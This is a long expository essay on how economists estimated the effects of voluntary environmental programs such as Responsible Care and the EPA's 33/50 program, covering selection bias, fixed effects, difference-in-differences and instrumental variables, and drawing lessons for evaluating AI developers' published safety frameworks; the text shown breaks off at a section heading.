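# What studies of voluntary environmental programs show about estimating the effect of AI safety frameworks

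## Voluntary programs and the problem of the counterfactual

A voluntary environmental program commits firms that choose to join it to do more than the law requires. Such programs multiplied in industrial countries during the 1990s. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, counted more than 40 sponsored by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and more than 300 agreements in the European Union. Japan has thousands, many between one firm and its municipality. Members usually get public recognition, sometimes technical help, and often a better chance of avoiding new regulation. Economists have tried to find out whether members pollute less because they joined.

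The developers of the most capable AI systems now publish their own safety policies. Researchers who want to know whether these policies change what developers do face the same problem that environmental economists faced with voluntary programs. Nobody can observe the same firm in the same years both inside and outside a program.

### Who sets up a program, and what it requires

Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* uses a scheme from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that sorts programs by who establishes them. An industry can write its own code, a regulator can make an open offer that any firm may accept or decline, or government and industry can negotiate an agreement. Negotiated agreements often come with a threat of regulation if they fail. Most are not legally binding, though some are contracts. Negotiated agreements are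 more common in Europe, and open offers are more common in North America. Economists have studied two American programs most closely, one an industry code and the other a regulator's open offer.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body for chemical firms, created the industry code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had been falling for a decade, and the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged every chemical firm's reputation. Any firm that wants to belong to the association has to adopt the code. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the program of the 1990s as having ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices on matters from emergency planning to the oversight of distributors. The codes prescribed activities rather than results.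 For instance, a member had to work at reducing its waste and releases, but no code specified by how much, and King and Lenox remark that a firm could meet the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each year the member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, adds that the association set no deadline for full implementation until 1996 and that, by its own account, it had not expelled anyone.

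The EPA launched the 33/50 program in 1991, naming it for its targets of cutting national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, both measured from 1988. The targets applied to the country as a whole, and a company joined by writing to the EPA and pledging a reduction of any size in any of the 17 chemicals. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, note that the EPA attached no penalty to refusing to join or to dropping out after a pledge. The EPA offered participants publicity, including a certificate of appreciation, and the chance to share techniques. It sent invitations in waves, starting in March 1991 with the 600 companies that had the largest releases and transfers. About 1,300 companies joined, a small minority of those the EPA approached, but they accounted for over 60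 percent of the 1988 emissions.

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and applying safeguards or limits in response. For each capability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, a typical framework sets a threshold at which the developer considers the risk serious. The developer commits to testing its models against that threshold and responding if a model reaches it, perhaps with tighter security around the model or restrictions on who may use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, when no law required them to. Like Responsible Care, a framework mostly describes procedures and lets the firm largely decide what is enough. But each AI developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it, instead of joining a shared program.

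### Why the Toxics Release Inventory mattered

To estimate a program's effect, a researcher needs the same measurements for firms inside and outside it, starting before the program began. Voluntary programs rarely produce such data. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring. Firms that report voluntarily can also choose what to report, so Vidovic and Khanna avoided voluntarily reported figures.

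The US studies could draw on the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a register of toxic releases by plant. A 1986 federal law requires manufacturing plants to report their releases and transfers of listed chemicals every year, and requires the EPA to make the reports public. In the period King and Lenox studied, a plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, either made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or used more than 10,000 pounds. They put the coverage at more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production volume. Plants must report whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary program. The reports begin with 1987, two years before Responsible Care and four before 33/50, so researchers can see how members behaved before they joined.

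The register does not record how much a plant produces, so King and Lenox had to use employee numbers from a commercial database to tell a cleaner plant from a smaller one. Harrison points out that plants may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A reported fall can come from a new estimation method or from relabelling waste so that it no longer counts. Such errors do little to distort a comparison if members and non-members make them equally, but they distort it considerably if membership gives a firm an extra reason to relabel.

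### The counterfactual

Program sponsors often report the change since a reference year, which can include reductions made before the program began. Canada's program for toxic chemicals, the Accelerated Reduction/Elimination of Toxics (ARET), started in 1994 but let each plant choose any year after 1987 as its base year. By the end of 1998, participants could claim a cut of 67 percent. Harrison calculates from the program's own figures that roughly half of that cut came before the program existed.

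Moving the reference year to the launch date helps, but an evaluator still needs the counterfactual, which is what members would have done had they not joined. The EPA says such an analysis should look for changes that would not have happened without the program, or would not have happened as widely or as quickly. For example, if a program leads a plant to make a cut in 1993 that it would otherwise have made in 1996, the program has an effect in 1993 but none by 1996.

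Since the counterfactual is invisible, researchers start from a comparison they can make, between members and non-members. That comparison mixes two quantities:

**observed gap between members and non-members = effect on members + selection bias**

The observed gap between members and non-members is the sum of the program's effect on members and selection bias. The effect on members is the average difference between what they did and what they would have done without joining. Selection bias is the difference between what members would have done without joining and what non-members did, and it is the part of the gap that would exist without the program. What members would have done without joining is unobserved, and it cancels when the two are added.

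Suppose members cut their emissions by 40 percent over five years and non-members by 30 percent. These figures and those in the table are invented. The gap of 10 percentage points is compatible with all of the following.

| What members would have cut anyway | Effect on members | Selection bias | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +20 points | −10 points | 10 points |
| 30% | +10 points | 0 | 10 points |
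| 40% | 0 | +10 points | 10 points |
| 45% | −5 points | +15 points | 10 points |

In the bottom row, members would have cut emissions more if they had stayed out of the program. The emissions data are the same in every row. A larger sample would measure the 10-point difference more precisely, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about how much of that difference is effect and how much is bias.

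Harrison doubts that asking firms what they would have done without a program works, because the answer depends on why they acted, and firms have reasons to slant their answers. A firm that cuts its emissions to save money or to please customers and investors would have done much the same without a program. A firm may also cut emissions to avoid regulation, in which case it wants the regulator to believe that market incentives alone will keep it clean.

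### Who joins, and which way that bends the comparison

A common worry is that firms join voluntary programs because they were improving anyway. A company that has already ordered new equipment loses nothing by signing a pledge and receives a certificate. Even without the program, it would have cut pollution more than the average non-member, so selection bias is positive and comparing members with non-members overstates the program's effect.

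Worse performers may also be more likely to join, for example to gain a reputation they have not earned. Economists call this adverse selection. King and Lenox expect it wherever an association cannot keep bad performers out, because membership makes firms look alike to outsiders and dirty firms gain most from that. If such firms had no plans to clean up, they would have cut pollution less than non-members even without the program. Selection bias is then negative, and comparing members with non-members understates the program's effect.

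The effect of adverse selection on an estimate depends largely on whether the researcher compares levels or changes. Comparing emission levels makes the program look worse than it is. If members emit 100 tons each and would have emitted 110 without the program, while non-members emit 60, the program has removed 10 tons per member, but members still look 40 tons worse. Comparing rates of improvement could bias the estimate in either direction. A dirty firm may be a laggard that intends to stay one, but it may also have the cheapest cuts still to make and face the most public pressure to make them. Harrison raises this problem about 33/50, where the heaviest emitters were the most likely to join and were also under the most pressure from the published TRI figures, with or without the program. An evaluator who knows only that dirty firms join therefore cannot tell which way to correct an estimate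 of improvement.

An older dispute over energy conservation programs of the 1970s concerned the same point. Some evaluators argued that volunteers are the people who can change most cheaply, so a simple comparison must exaggerate the benefit. Keating replied in 1989 that volunteers may be those with the most to gain from the program, who would have done less than others without it. Harrison thinks Keating's argument fits programs that pay a subsidy, since people who have already made the investment cannot claim it. A program that offers only recognition stays open to firms that have already borne the costs, and attracts them. Overstating the benefit is therefore the more likely error for schemes like 33/50, though this conclusion rests on an argument about incentives, not on measurements.

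Shirking, which economists call moral hazard, means joining a program without making the effort it requires. Unlike adverse selection, which concerns who joins and is a form of selection bias, shirking happens after firms join and is part of the program's effect. It can reduce that effect to zero, or below zero if membership shields a firm from outside pressure and the firm then relaxes. In raw data, either problem can appear as members doing no better than other firms. The two need different remedies, because screening applicants does not prevent members from shirking later, and audits after entry do not show what a member would have done outside the program.

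### Three ways to estimate the effect

If a sponsor admitted firms by lottery, members and non-members would differ only by chance, and selection bias would average out to zero. Harrison recommends something close to this, a pilot phase in which a randomly chosen group of firms is barred from joining. Neither Responsible Care nor 33/50 used random assignment. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih observe in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that without it, the decision to join may be correlated with the outcome under study. The textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* points out that a statistical model, however elaborate, can deal with selection bias only in combination with some fact about how units came to receive the treatment. Each method below relies on an assumption in place of random assignment.

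**Fixed effects** compare each firm or plant with itself over time. The researcher gives every plant its own constant in the regression, which absorbs whatever is permanently different about it, such as its location or an unusually careful owner. The estimate is valid only if nothing else that affects emissions changed at a plant around the time it joined. A new manager who both signs the pledge and replaces the boilers would violate this condition. Because King and Lenox used yearly improvement as their outcome, their constants remove steady differences in the pace of improvement as well as in dirtiness.

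**Difference-in-differences** takes the change among members and subtracts the change among non-members over the same period. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, used it on Tox-Minus, a program that Ohio launched in 2007 by inviting 100 of its largest emitters. In slightly simplified form their equation is:

emissions = α + β₁ × member + β₂ × after + β₃ × (member × after) + other factors + error

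β₁ is the constant gap between the groups, β₂ is the change common to both, and β₃ is the extra change among members, which is the estimated effect. The method assumes that without the program both groups would have changed by the same amount. The comparison of 40 with 30 percent above is a difference-in-differences, and every row of the table except the one with zero bias breaks this assumption. The estimate also depends on the unit. If members go from 100 tons to 60 and non-members from 50 to 35, members did better by 10 percentage points or by 25 tons, and if the groups' trends are equal in one unit, they generally differ in the other. Griffiths and colleagues made the assumption more plausible by first matching each participant to a non-participant with a similar estimated probability of joining, but matching adjusts only for differences that the researcher has data on.

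An **instrumental variable** is a factor that changes the chance of joining but affects the outcome only through joining. In a hypothetical example, a regulator mails invitations to firms at random. Half of the invited firms join, as do a tenth of the others. Invited firms cut emissions by 34 percent on average, and the rest by 30 percent. The invitation raises membership by 40 percentage points and the average cut by 4, so joining increases the cut by 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points for firms whose decision depended on the letter. The assumption that fails most easily is that the invitation affects emissions only through joining, since a firm may read the letter as a warning and clean up without joining. Something like this seems to have happened in Ohio, where Griffiths and colleagues found that an invitation to Tox-Minus led to lower emissions whether or not the plant joined. They also judged valid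 instruments hard to find for voluntary programs and did not attempt the method.

### The effect of joining and the effect of the program's existence

All three methods estimate how joining affected members, but people who argue over voluntary programs often want to know how the program's existence affected the industry as a whole. King and Lenox state these as separate hypotheses, one that members of Responsible Care improve faster than non-members, and the other that the whole chemical industry improves faster after 1989 than before.

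The answers can differ widely. Suppose, as before, that members cut 40 percent and non-members 30, and that there is no selection bias, so joining added 10 points. If every firm would have cut 20 percent without the program, and non-members reached 30 by copying what members had learned, then the program's existence added 20 points among members and 10 among non-members. Comparing the two groups measures only the difference between those effects. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, warn that once information has spread, even a successful program may show no gap at all. Suppose instead that the program persuaded legislators to drop a rule that would have forced every firm to cut 50 percent. Its existence then reduced the cuts by 10 points among members and 20 among non-members, though joining still added 10. Harrison considers a comparison with the regulation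 that might have been adopted the most demanding test of a voluntary program, and the relevant one wherever the program substitutes for regulation.

The industry-wide question is also harder to answer from data, because the program may have affected every firm, leaving no comparison group. The obvious alternative, comparing the industry before and after the program, can mislead, as Canada's pollutant register shows. On-site releases from plants that reported throughout fell by 37 percent between 1993 and 1998, and some commentators credited such registers with prompting voluntary cuts. But when Harrison and Antweiler excluded the pulp and paper industry, which had come under new national rules, and a Quebec plant that had faced enforcement action, they found that releases from the remaining plants had risen by 7 percent.

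Another approach is to compare the chemicals a program targets with those it doesn't. Prakash does this for 33/50, comparing the 17 targeted chemicals with the rest of the TRI, and takes the faster decline of the 17 as a sign that the program worked. But the choice of chemicals introduces selection bias again. The EPA picked the 17 partly because firms could reduce them with known techniques, so they might well have declined faster without any program.

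## Correcting for who joins, in studies of Responsible Care

Two studies have tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the differences between firms that join and firms that don't. King and Lenox compared each firm and plant with itself over time, while Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used instrumental variables. Both used data from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), and neither found that joining made members cleaner. The evidence that joining made them dirtier is weaker, and it varies with the method and even between two versions of the same study.

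### The program from 1989 to 2002

Responsible Care began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed public opinion around its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged Dow by what they thought of the chemical industry (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004, *Responsible Care*). A company that cleaned up alone would therefore gain little credit for it. The Canadian trade association had written a one-page statement of policy in 1979, but several members hesitated to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the association made signing a condition of membership.

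The US association's 1989 version was also compulsory for members. According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the association adopted it partly because self-regulation might cut pollution more cheaply than government rules. No outsider checked the members' yearly self-assessments, and the association expelled no companies, although its stated policy was to revoke the membership of any that persistently ignored the codes. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox point out that executives of member firms made up the board, and that antitrust law often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another.

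Nash recounts that the association tightened the rules step by step. At first, only the consultant who added up the results knew how each member was doing. In 1994 the association introduced optional verification, in which a team of industry managers and outsiders checked that a firm had the required systems. The team would confirm, for instance, that the firm had a written plan for transport accidents, but not that the plan worked. In 1996 the board decided to give a committee the names of lagging firms, and board members and staff then urged those firms to do more. Some of them reportedly resigned under the pressure. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. The association made outside certification compulsory only in the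 overhaul that began in 2002.

Because of these changes, the two studies evaluated slightly different versions of the program. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before most of the tightening, while Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's run to 2001. The resignations can also produce selection bias, because if laggards leave, the remaining members look better on average even if none of them has changed.

King and Lenox saw reasons why a program without penalties might succeed or fail. Executives might shame lagging colleagues at association meetings, managers might take on new values, and firms might learn techniques from one another. But members might also shirk. King and Lenox therefore tested two opposing hypotheses, that members would improve faster than non-members and that they would improve more slowly.

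### Measuring a plant against its own sector

King and Lenox's data cover 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of food colouring would not count as much as a pound of phosgene, a chemical weapon. Each weight is one divided by the size, in pounds, of the smallest accidental spill that requires emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

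Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. To allow for this, King and Lenox estimated a separate equation for each narrow sector of the industry in each year:

predicted emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus the emissions predicted from its size and sector, divided by the typical deviation from prediction. Size is the number of employees. A positive value means the plant is dirtier than others of its size and sector. A firm's relative emissions are the average of its plants' values, with larger plants given more weight.

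Suppose plants of a certain size in one sector emit 1,000 units on average, with a typical deviation of 400, and one such plant emits 1,400. Its relative emissions are +1. The next year it emits 1,200, but the average for similar plants has fallen to 800 and the typical deviation is still 400. Its relative emissions are still +1, so its relative improvement is zero, although it has cut emissions by a seventh. The measure can therefore show whether members improved faster than the rest of their sector, but not whether the whole sector improved.

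The size figures are the weak point of this calculation. King and Lenox had employee numbers for 1996 and worked backwards to estimate size in earlier years, mostly using a ratio in the TRI that compares each year's production with the previous year's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider the ratio close to useless. They say a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report it as 0.8, 8 or 80. Such an error makes a plant look much larger or smaller than it was, and so cleaner or dirtier for its size. They used employee numbers for each year instead.

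### Which firms were members

In 1990 the members were, on average, larger than other chemical firms, more focused on chemicals, and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students in New York whether they recognised it or its brands. Members also operated in more polluting sectors and, within a sector, emitted more than other firms of their size.

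King and Lenox had predicted that dirtier firms would be more likely to join, because they have the most to gain from looking like everyone else. But the pattern in 1990 is weak evidence of that motive, because the program applied automatically to firms already in the trade association, many of which had joined for its lobbying and other services. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89 percent of the observations on members' plants concern firms that had belonged to the association in 1988 and 1989, before the program, compared with 5 percent of the observations on non-members' plants.

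Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are more informative because they knew about the code when they applied. They were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations. They acknowledge that members may only have looked dirtier, either because they reported their emissions more fully or because they produced more per worker.

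Either way, members and non-members differed before the program could have had much effect, so King and Lenox compared rates of improvement instead of levels of emissions.

### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox first used a plain regression to compare members' and non-members' yearly relative improvement from 1990 to 1996, holding constant their relative emissions, the dirtiness of their sectors, their size, their focus on chemicals and how well known they were. They then added fixed effects. The table gives both sets of results, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors. A negative number means members improved more slowly than non-members. When an interval includes zero, the estimate is not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for it.

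| Unit of comparison | Plain regression | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (−0.072 to −0.018) | −0.070 (−0.148 to +0.008) |
| Plants | −0.021 (−0.037 to −0.005) | −0.009 (−0.050 to +0.032) |

In the plain regression, members improved significantly more slowly than other firms. Most of that result comes from adjusting for how dirty firms were initially. The unadjusted difference, calculated from the correlations and standard deviations that King and Lenox publish, is close to zero, at about −0.006 a year. But members were dirtier, and dirty firms generally improved faster than clean ones, so members should have improved faster than average but did not.

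Whether that reflects badly on the program depends on why dirty firms improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that these firms face more pressure and can still make cheaper cuts, in which case the members' record is disappointing. They also suggest that some of the improvement is due to chance. A firm with an accidental release has high emissions that year and normal emissions the next, which looks like improvement. If members were dirty for lasting reasons, such as making products that the sector categories fail to distinguish, their emissions would not be expected to fall in this way. The regression would then show members improving too slowly even if the program had no effect.

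Fixed effects deal with this problem by giving each firm its own constant, which absorbs any lasting difference between firms. But they also discard most of the evidence. If a firm was a member throughout 1990 to 1996, its constant absorbs the effect of membership as well. Only firms that joined or left during those years contribute to the estimate, and few can have done so, since membership rose from 130 to 160 among some 1,500 firms.

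The firm-level estimate lost its statistical significance for this reason. It became more negative, moving from −0.045 to −0.070, but its standard error nearly tripled, so this is not evidence that the effect was zero. The plant-level estimate moved closer to zero, but its confidence interval runs from a harm more than twice as large as the plain regression estimated to a modest benefit. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that membership slowed improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed improvement up. Their firm-level results support the second claim better than their plant-level results do.

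### The industry before and after 1990

King and Lenox also tested whether the industry improved faster after the program began. Relative emissions cannot show this, because they average zero in every sector and year, so King and Lenox compared the yearly percentage cut in toxicity-weighted emissions in 1987–1989 with that in 1990–1996. For the earlier period, they counted a firm as a member if it belonged to the trade association.

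After 1990, the yearly cut grew by about 11 percentage points among non-member firms and by less than 2 points among member firms. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before the program. Their results for individual plants are more favorable to members, whose yearly cuts grew by about 6 points in the plain regression and 11 with fixed effects. Cuts at non-members' plants still grew more, by 13 and 19 points. The firm-level and plant-level results may differ because a company with thirty plants counts once in the firm-level regression and thirty times in the plant-level one.

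Members sped up less than non-members in all four regressions. This difference-in-differences remains statistically significant even with fixed effects. Nearly every member went from having no program to having one in 1990, so the estimate does not depend on the few firms that later joined or left. It is therefore stronger evidence against the program than the comparison of rates after 1990 alone.

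The estimate is valid only if members and non-members would have changed their pace of improvement by the same amount without the program. That would not hold if large, well-known firms made their easy cuts early and smaller firms then caught up. King and Lenox's figures don't support this explanation, because association members were not improving noticeably faster before 1990, but they measure that difference imprecisely. The baseline is also short. It covers the first three years of the register, and the association, now the American Chemistry Council, dates the program's launch to 1988 in its *Responsible Care overview*. If members had begun to act by then, part of the program's effect is in the baseline and the estimate makes the program look worse than it was.

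The result is also consistent with Responsible Care having done some good. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to firms outside it.

### Separating the decision to join from the pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had not settled the matter. The plain regression could be wrong in either direction, and the fixed-effects estimate may have been insignificant only because so few firms changed status and the production figures were so poor. They assembled data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001, and wrote down two equations. In simplified form, the first describes a plant's pollution:

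pollution = λ × last year's pollution + δ × member + other factors + error

Pollution is the logarithm of the plant's toxicity-weighted air emissions per employee, so a δ of 0.05 means that members pollute about 5 percent more. The other factors include plant and firm size, prices and output in the sub-industry, and the income, education and race of nearby residents. Each sub-industry and each year also has its own constant.

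The second equation describes the firm's decision. A firm joins if

net benefits summed over all its plants + net benefits to the firm as a whole + unobserved factors ≥ 0

Selection bias arises if the unobserved factors in this equation are related to the error in the first. This could happen, for example, if companies with old equipment that is expensive to clean join for the sake of their reputation.

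The second equation also suggests a solution. A company decides whether to join for all its plants at once, but each plant has its own emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow facing pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the code then costs Dow less, or benefits it more, so Dow is more likely to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. Conditions in New Jersey should not directly change emissions in Louisiana, so they can serve as an instrument for the Louisiana plant's membership.

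### Whether the instruments affect pollution only through joining

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used six instruments, three of which describe the firm's other plants. The first is the share of those plants' pollution that falls under strict federal standards for hazardous air pollutants, since a firm that has to cut these emissions anyway gives up less by joining. The second is how polluting the plants' sub-industries are. The third describes the plants' surroundings, including local poverty and education and whether the county meets air quality standards.

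All three instruments require that what happens at one plant has no direct effect on another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger state that they assume no spillover of pollution-control techniques between a firm's plants. This is a strong assumption because engineers who have learned to control a solvent in New Jersey can do the same in Louisiana. A firm could also respond to strict rules in one place by moving its dirtiest production to another. The instruments also predict membership rather poorly. For example, in one version of the model, firms were more likely to join if their plants were in better-educated neighbourhoods, but also if the plants were in poorer ones.

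The fourth instrument is the share of other plants in the same sub-industry whose owners are members. A firm may feel pressure to join when its competitors have. Because each sub-industry has its own constant, only changes in this share over time matter. The instrument is invalid if a shock, such as a new production process or an activist campaign, leads firms in a sub-industry both to join and to cut pollution. It is also invalid if non-members learn from the members around them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried a separate constant for each sub-industry in each year, which would absorb such shocks, and report similar results, but these constants also leave very little variation in the instrument.

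The fifth instrument is whether the firm belonged to the trade association in 1988 and 1989. For an otherwise average plant, this raises the probability of membership from 7 to 40 percent. Its advantage is that firms that joined before the code existed cannot have joined because of it. But they may still differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution, and King and Lenox found that the association's members in 1990 were dirtier than other firms even after allowing for size and sector. Including last year's emissions in the pollution equation removes some of this difference, but not differences in how fast firms would have improved anyway. Since 89 percent of members' observations and only 5 percent of non-members' come from firms that belonged in 1988 and 1989, the instrument divides the sample almost exactly as membership does. Most hidden differences between members and non-members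 will therefore also exist between these firms and the rest.

The sixth, lagged membership, is the most doubtful. It records whether the plant's owner was a member the year before. It predicts membership very well, raising the probability for an average plant from under 2 percent to 91 percent, because it is nearly the same thing as membership. It therefore has the same bias. If a firm joined in 1993 because its plants were old and hard to clean, they were probably still old and hard to clean in 1994. Using 1993 membership to predict 1994 membership removes only the bias from firms whose circumstances changed in that year.

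Lagged membership also fails if the program takes time to work. Suppose a firm joins in 1993 and orders equipment that starts running in 1994. Its 1993 membership then directly reduces its 1994 pollution, whether or not it is still a member. Controlling for the previous year's pollution does not help, because the equipment was not yet running in 1993.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked the instruments with a standard test of whether different instruments imply the same effect. If only one instrument is invalid, the estimates should differ, and the test found no conflict. However, it cannot detect a flaw that the instruments share, and past membership of the program and past membership of the association probably share one, because both identify much the same firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

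### The estimates in the working paper

The working paper includes versions of the model without lagged membership, which the table compares with the main versions. The first two rows cover all plants, so they leave out the three instruments based on a firm's other plants, which can't be calculated for firms with only one plant. The last column measures how strongly the instruments predict membership. Values below roughly 11 to 19, depending on the row, would be a warning that the instruments are too weak.

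| Sample and instruments | Effect on pollution | Standard error | Strength of instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants, three instruments | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2,025 |
| All plants, without lagged membership | 0.05 | 0.04 | 62 |
| Firms with several plants, all six instruments | 0.03 | 0.03 | 726 |
| Firms with several plants, without lagged membership | 0.03 | 0.05 | 21 |

Dropping the most doubtful instrument does not change the estimates, but it makes the instruments far weaker and the estimates less certain, especially in the bottom row, where the 95 percent interval runs from about −7 to +13 percent. Every row still uses earlier association membership as an instrument, so agreement between the rows does not show that this instrument is valid.

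None of these estimates is statistically significant. For the main result, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give a 95 percent interval from −2 to +12 percent, and stress that even the most favourable figure, −2 percent, is a small reduction. If the instruments are valid, this interval puts a limit on how much good the program could have done, which is more informative than only reporting that no significant effect was found.

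The limit applies to a single year, so the working paper rules out a large immediate benefit but not a moderate one that builds up gradually. In the same equation, the coefficient on last year's pollution is about 0.9, so about nine-tenths of any reduction carries over to the next year, when membership adds another. On those figures, a benefit of 2 percent a year would accumulate to about 13 percent after twelve years of membership. The effect at the upper end of the interval would also accumulate, and pollution would more than double.

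The plain regression on the same data gives a coefficient of about 0.2. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger attribute the difference between 0.2 and 0.05 to adverse selection, in which firms that find it hard to cut pollution join to improve their image. This is plausible and agrees with King and Lenox's finding that members were dirtier. But correcting for who joins may not explain the whole difference, because the instrumented version also uses pollution two years earlier to correct the figure for last year's pollution. One year's emissions are an erratic measure of how dirty a plant normally is, so in the plain regression the membership coefficient can pick up differences between plants that this measure misses.

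Some versions of the model do show harm. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger let the effect differ between periods, they estimated that members polluted 7 percent more than comparable non-members in 1990–1995. With shorter periods, the estimate was 9 percent for both 1990–1992 and 1999–2001. They emphasise that industry-wide pollution per employee was falling by 6 percent a year, so joining would cancel about a year's progress. These results are weak evidence of harm, because they are significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the estimates for the periods between those two are smaller and not significant.

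Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tested whether some group of plants improved despite the average result. Among 18,850 observations, each covering one plant in one year, they estimate a significant reduction in pollution in 373 and a significant increase in 7,178. The estimated effects were most favorable at plants that had polluted heavily the year before, where shared techniques may have helped, and least favorable at clean plants. These counts come from applying a single equation to every plant, so they are not thousands of separate findings, and any error in the equation affects them all.

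### The published version

The 2013 journal version reaches a harsher conclusion. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years, and finds that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Relative to plant size, the increase was 15.1 percent. Over the same period, pollution at all plants in the sample fell by 4 percent a year.

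The sample grew by about a fifth, which could matter if the added plants were unusual. The instruments also changed. The published summary lists the traits of a firm's other plants, earlier association membership and participation in the industry, but not lagged membership. Lagged membership was the least credible instrument, so the published estimate is more trustworthy in that respect. Its removal probably does not explain the higher figure by itself, since dropping it made no difference to the estimates in the working paper.

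A third possibility is that the two numbers measure different things. The working paper's 5 percent is what membership adds in one year, given last year's pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried a model that replaced last year's pollution with a constant for each plant, so that the coefficient measures the whole difference membership makes. The estimate rose to 11 percent but was still not significant. If the published model also measures the whole difference, the results of the working paper and the published paper are closer than their headline figures suggest. The headline results alone do not show how much each change contributed.

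The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore fairly robust. It holds in King and Lenox's data and in both versions of the later study, across different samples, measures of size and sets of instruments. The finding that membership increased pollution is less robust. Most estimates suggest an increase, but their size and statistical significance depend on choices that reasonable researchers could disagree about, and the same two researchers seem to have changed their minds about them.

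### Limits of the studies, and the industry's reply

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add three caveats. Their comparison understates Responsible Care's benefits if the program also led non-members to cut pollution, although they expect that members would have gained more from any shared knowledge. Their data end before outside certification began. They also evaluated only the code on pollution, and because the program began in response to Bhopal, managers may have concentrated on preventing accidents. They found some support for this when they studied accidents, which happened less often at members' plants than their model predicted they would have without the program.

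Finger and Gamper-Rabindran discuss that work in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* and offer a reason why pollution did not fall. Cutting toxic releases usually takes capital investment, either to redesign processes or to buy equipment that treats waste. Several of the chemicals in the TRI are unregulated, so the investment may bring the firm little in return. A code that lets each firm choose its own targets does not change that. This would explain why a program had no effect, but not why it made pollution worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that it may have done so because regulators watched members less closely, or because firms treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which from their study.

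The Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, reported the industry's response to King and Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, did not dispute the estimates there. He wrote that the program had changed significantly during 2002, with a modern management system in place of the old codes and a new security program with third-party verification. This is a fair point, since no study of the 1990s can show how the later program performed. He also noted that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative, but that recognition is not evidence about emissions. A spokeswoman for Georgia-Pacific, a member company, said that it believed in the program's goals but could not give details of its compliance.

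Moffet and colleagues present a more favourable case from Canada, where the association began outside verification in 1994. Its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues do not credit Responsible Care with the whole cut, because compulsory emissions reporting, legal limits on some chemicals and the government's own voluntary program, ARET, also began in those years. They interviewed members and outsiders, including officials and environmental advocates, and both groups agreed that Responsible Care had helped to ensure that all members made cuts, not only a few leaders. Outsiders had less reason than members to flatter the program, so their agreement is some evidence that it helped. But without figures for comparable firms outside the association, nobody can tell how much of the cut would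 have happened anyway.

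## Allowing for reductions already under way, in studies of the 33/50 program

The 33/50 program set a target that anyone could check against the Toxics Release Inventory, and companies met it a year early. But releases of the 17 targeted chemicals were already falling when the EPA sent out its first invitations in 1991, and economists disagree about how much the program added to that decline. Although they used the same inventory and many of the same plants, their estimates differ, partly because they allowed for the earlier decline in different ways and partly because they disagreed about which plants had joined.

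### How companies met the targets

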